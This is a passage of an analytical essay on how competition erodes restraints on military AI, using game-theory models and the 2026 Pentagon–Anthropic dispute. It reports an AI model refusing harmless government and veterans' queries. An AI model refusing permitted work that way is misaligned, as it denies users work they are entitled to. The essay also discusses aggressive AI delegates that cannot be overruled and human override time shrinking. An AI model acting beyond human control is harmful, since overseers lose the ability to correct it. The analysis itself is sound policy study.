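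The cadets in the experiment trusted the adviser more when told that it had been tested extensively. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time in that case, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but an aggressive AI that behaves well in tests would earn the same trust. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate, so approval may get weaker as the AI improves.

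The cadets were students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, not officers under attack. In the easier rounds, they could also see the aircraft for themselves, which many real approvers cannot do. An officer who receives only the AI's summary cannot check it this way. That officer may apply the state's 99% threshold perfectly and still approve a strike on a false alarm, because the AI supplied the estimate.

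## How competition wears restraints down

A government may understand the dangers of a less restrained AI and still want one because its rival has one or might get one first. Whether copying the rival makes sense depends on how fast the risk of war grows once both sides have loosened their AI's restraints.

### Two games between rival states

Two simple games built on the base case illustrate how the answer can differ. The settlements come from the bargaining model, but the risks of war are invented.

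Suppose that A and B can each lift their AI's ban on attacking the other's electricity grid, and that each removal adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accidental war. If only A lifts its ban, the two sides have a 98% chance of reaching a settlement that gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, and a 2% chance of a war worth 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. On average, A gets 0.545 and B gets 0.445. If both lift their bans, the settlement again gives each side 0.5, but the chance of war rises to 4% and war is worth only 0.2 to each. Each side then gets 0.488 on average.

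Now suppose the bans stay in place, but each side can install the AI that counts its state's cost of war as 0.05 instead of 0.2. Bargaining fails 10% of the time if one side installs this AI and 50% if both do.

| | Neither side does it | Only A does it | Both sides do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ban on grid attacks | 0.5 each | A 0.545, B 0.445 | 0.488 each |
| Installing an aggressive AI | 0.5 each | A 0.5475, B 0.4125 | 0.4 each |

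Each government does better by lifting its ban on grid attacks, whatever the other does. If B keeps its ban, A gets 0.545 by lifting its own and 0.5 by keeping it. If B lifts its ban, A gets 0.488 by lifting its own and 0.445 by keeping it. Both therefore lift their bans and end up with less than they started with, which is a prisoner's dilemma. This holds as long as each removal adds less than about 14 points of risk. Above that, a government whose rival has lifted its ban does better by keeping its own.

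With aggressive AIs, copying the rival is a mistake. If A has installed one, B gets 0.4125 by keeping an AI that shares its own view and only 0.4 by installing an aggressive one too. This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure the other won't should swerve.

The contrast depends on the assumed risks. If two aggressive AIs failed to reach agreement less than about 44% of the time, each side would again benefit from copying the other's aggressive AI, and both would end up with one. Fershtman and Judd's firms are in that position, because two aggressive managers lower each other's profits without causing anything as damaging as a war.

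There is some reason to expect the risk to grow faster with aggressive AIs than with lifted bans. Lifting a ban on grid attacks widens the bargaining range, so it adds danger only through accidents, and a second independent source of accidents roughly doubles that danger. Each aggressive AI reduces the margin for misjudgment by the same amount, so if small misjudgments are more common than large ones, the second AI adds more failures than the first. But nobody has measured how often such AIs would fail to agree, and the jump from 10% to 50% is only a guess at the size of the effect.

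Some safeguards also produce a game of chicken. One example is the rule that an AI must hold its fire until someone confirms an attack, when striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.25. If only A drops the rule, splitting the remaining range of settlements evenly leaves B with 0.375. If B drops it too, no settlement is stable, and a war at even odds leaves B with 0.3. B therefore does better by keeping its rule, even though the settlement favors A. The pressure to copy a rival is clearest for limits on what an AI may attack, where each removal adds a small risk.

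A longer rivalry gives both sides a reason to hold back. If A lifts its ban on grid attacks first, it gains 0.045 each round until B does the same, then loses 0.012 each round compared with mutual restraint. If B lifts its ban after one round, A loses what it gained in nearly four more rounds. Governments that look far enough ahead could both keep their bans, but only if each can quickly detect when the other lifts its ban.

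### Racing to commit first

When copying a rival's aggressive AI is a mistake, the side that goes first has an advantage. If A's aggressive AI is in place and B knows it, B does best to give way, so each side has a reason to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, named this problem the "commitment race" in 2019.

Rushing to commit is dangerous because a state that commits early knows less about its adversary and is more likely to demand too much. But if it waits to learn more, the other side may commit first. Both may also commit at about the same time, before either learns what the other has done. In Schelling's example, the army that burned its bridge relied on the enemy seeing the fire while the enemy could still retreat.

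Once both sides have committed to aggressive AIs, each has little reason to back out first. In the game above, a side that replaces its aggressive AI raises its payoff from 0.4 to 0.4125. If it waits and the other side backs out instead, it gets 0.5475. Both may therefore keep their aggressive AIs for a long time, each hoping the other will tire of the risk.

A could build an AI that is aggressive only toward adversaries who have not already committed themselves. This would avoid the collision, but an adversary who knew about it would have an even stronger reason to commit first.

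No government is known to have entered a commitment race with AI. The documented cases of competition weakening restraints concern safeguards, and the best documented is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's strategy and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic sued, so much of the story is in court records. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only a contract to enforce these limits, with no technical means of doing so, and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

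In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

A demand to one company then became policy for every company selling AI services to the military. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". (An AI is aligned if it pursues the objectives its developers and users intend.) The strategy orders officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and says the department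 must use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's objection on weapons was therefore mainly about Claude's limitations, which a better model might one day overcome.

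Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the District Court, he called the company's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

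Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On August 27, the District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. It also found that the statute behind the designation covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. But the court noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory would not have put Anthropic's two limits back into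 a contract.

Anthropic's victory was also incomplete, because Hegseth had used a second statute to exclude the company. Anthropic challenged that exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, even without a hostile motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

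The Pentagon had objected to terms in a contract, but the majority's definition also covers refusals that a developer builds into a model. Unless a later ruling changes this, a supplier that trains its model to refuse a lawful military task risks losing all its work for the department. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

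On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of "military-tuned" models.

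### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon had a serious argument about who should decide how the military fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes the brief the America First Policy Institute filed in support of the government. The brief argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

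Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack would hardly have time to wait for a company to return a call. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The fear that Anthropic could change or switch off Claude during a battle was less well founded. No one disputed in the district court that a deployed model stays as it is and that Anthropic cannot access it. The company would have to train a new model to change its behavior, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test that model before approving it for use. The concern about a refusal already built into the model is harder to dismiss. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion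 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it reasonable to worry about lives lost if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations.

### OpenAI and "minimal refusal rates"

On February 27, the day of Trump's order, OpenAI signed an agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The company already had a Pentagon contract from 2025 and had been negotiating an expansion before the deadline, so it did not simply take its rival's place.

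A document from those negotiations shows that at least part of the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the document, a contract modification that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. It called for OpenAI to test and refine "mission models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

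OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this clause was ever in force. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A Pentagon spokesperson said no active contract with the company contains the phrase.

There are reasons to be cautious about the denials. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Another document shows that both parties agreed on February 6 to a version with the same number. But the government had not released the version it called correct, so the public could not check either account. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.

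By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to build one. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text in that section.

OpenAI has also published limits that resemble Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 8 statement in which OpenAI says its contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The Intercept reports that the deal's wording ultimately permits anything the government considers legal. Amodei, who had an obvious interest in the comparison, called the protections "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

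If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon excluded one supplier over limits much like those it accepted from OpenAI. One possible explanation is that OpenAI left the government to decide when the limits apply. In that case, the two companies' limits could be worded almost identically but restrain the military very differently.

### Promises that developers withdrew themselves

Developers have also loosened their own rules without an ultimatum. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025, and two executives cited global competition for AI leadership when explaining the new principles.

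Anthropic had promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The promise did not concern military use, and although the new version took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth, the shared date does not show that the Pentagon had anything to do with the change.

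Companies sometimes restrain themselves despite competition. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei described this as a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* adds that he called the delay a substantial concession, because the leading American companies are only a few months apart and usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months. The share price rose 8%, so investors did not seem to object. But the delay is voluntary, and the company can shorten or cancel it.

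### Where the pressure comes from

The American record shows several pressures behind this, and foreign competition, including with China, is not the best documented of them. The Department of War's strategy refers to an "AI arms race" and to staying ahead of adversaries, but its public text names no rival country and does not claim that any adversary has removed restrictions that the United States still has. This is equally consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a government lifts its ban whatever its rival does, and with a government that dislikes vendors' restrictions for domestic reasons and would have removed them anyway.

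The evidence is clearer for competition between suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic directly that others would accept the work without its conditions, and one of them signed a classified agreement three days later. The strategy also tells program managers to build systems whose components can be replaced at commercial speed. This is sensible engineering, but it reduces the bargaining power of any supplier that wants to set conditions.

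How much a supplier loses by refusing depends on its other customers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The court was skeptical that the company's reputation had been harmed and noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small company that sells only to the military would find it much harder to refuse than a large developer with millions of civilian users, which can survive without the Pentagon.

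Pressure to deploy quickly weakens safeguards even when nobody objects to them. The strategy sets a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. An evaluation that takes two months would miss the target, however useful it was. Program leaders must report deployment speed every month, but the strategy sets no comparable measure for accidents avoided.

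Users' frustration with refusals gives officials another reason to loosen restraints, apart from competition with rivals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the District Court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied. Yet the government raised the incident repeatedly in court. Steptoe reports that the appeals judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, presumably the same incident. Tests using veterans' questions have found far higher refusal rates. Developers that let their models refuse harmless requests therefore make important refusals harder to defend.

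Better models add to the pressure to loosen restrictions, because each improvement increases the benefit lost by keeping them in place. CNAS points out that an AI that analyzes intelligence well becomes more valuable with access to more data, and that a good planning system is most useful when connected to command systems. Competition for market share also makes it hard for developers to justify moving scarce staff and computing power from the next product to alignment research.

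### Chinese practice and aggressive training

Much less is public about what China does. CNAS reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems as Chinese models improve. In a 2024 paper, researchers including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a model they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Meta's license prohibited military use, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

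None of this shows which refusals, approvals or rules of engagement the PLA keeps. An American official may be right to assume that China has removed all these restraints, but that would justify lifting an American ban only if copying China were the best response. Chinese planners can read the Pentagon's strategy, so they have better evidence about American intentions than Americans have about Chinese ones.

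Everything in the American record so far concerns removed safeguards. The January strategy, the court rulings and the draft clause in OpenAI's contract discuss what a model may do or how often it refuses. None describes training a model to mind war less than the government does. The "military-tuned" models that Vincent mentions might have altered preferences, but the phrase could just as well mean that they are familiar with military vocabulary. The strategy also has classified annexes, and a government that wanted an aggressive AI as a bargaining tool might not announce it until the AI was ready. The lack of any mention of such training in the public documents is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

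Competition could also produce aggressive preferences without anyone asking for them. Suppose a defense ministry buys whichever model wins most of its simulated crises. In Payne's open-ended games, whose rules rewarded escalation, that would have been Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the more restrained GPT-5.2. The ministry would think it was buying skill, but it could end up with a model that was more aggressive than the ministry itself, and its suppliers would learn to build more models like it.

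The strategy's demand for "objective" models could have a similar effect. The strategy rules out "ideological" tuning that interferes with truthful answers and orders officials to create benchmarks for objectivity. If a benchmark treated reluctance to recommend force as ideological, developers would have a reason to train it out of their models. The strategy doesn't require such a benchmark, but this is a risk to watch for when the tests become public.

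### What slows the erosion

Courts can protect a supplier from punishment, but they cannot make a military accept the supplier's limits. Anthropic's August victory made it safer for companies to criticize the Pentagon, and the September ruling made it riskier to build restrictions into a model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, and from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. This support matters because Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere works only if another supplier will accept the terms.

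A law would remove much of the competition between suppliers over restraints. "Any lawful use" still excludes illegal uses, so if Congress required human judgment over autonomous weapons, no company could win a contract by offering to do without it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. But a national law binds only one side in the competition between states, and legislators move more slowly than a department that wants new models within 30 days.

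Allies can penalize a government for removing a safeguard. A government bound by Additional Protocol I might, for instance, refuse to pass targeting data to an American system if it could not confirm that the system checks for civilians. In the game with the electricity grid, lifting the ban gains a government 0.045 if its rival has kept its own ban and 0.043 if the rival has lifted it. If allies imposed a penalty of 0.05 in either case, both governments would do better by keeping their bans. Allies would have to make the penalty clear before a government decides, or it could not influence the decision.

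Commanders' desire for control works against both kinds of unrestrained AI, but more strongly against aggressive preferences. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. An aggressive AI that nobody could overrule would have more power over those operations than any supplier. The appeals judges raised a related concern at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the worry that "the model is still unpredictable", while Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were explaining why the Pentagon might exclude a model, but this worry is an even better reason not to let a model make irreversible decisions. The worry also gives developers a commercial reason to work on alignment. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what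 militaries let AI do.

Another argument is that leaders will not delegate irreversibly to a system that forecasts badly. A leader who doubts an aggressive AI's prediction of how much the adversary will concede will want to be able to overrule it, and being able to overrule it removes most of the reason for installing it. GPT-5.2's poor forecasts in Payne's games and the models' inconsistent answers in the nuclear benchmark give leaders good reason for doubt.

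This argument is convincing for now but may not remain so. Forecasts will probably improve, and a leader who expects to die in a first strike may prefer an unreliable delegate to none. Leaders can also lose control without deciding to give it up. Suppose a missile-defense system gives an officer 60 seconds to cancel a launch. The ministry cuts this to 20 seconds after the enemy builds a faster missile, and a later upgrade cuts it to 5. No one proposed an irreversible delegate, and the officer still has the formal power to stop the system, but no longer has time to look at the radar.
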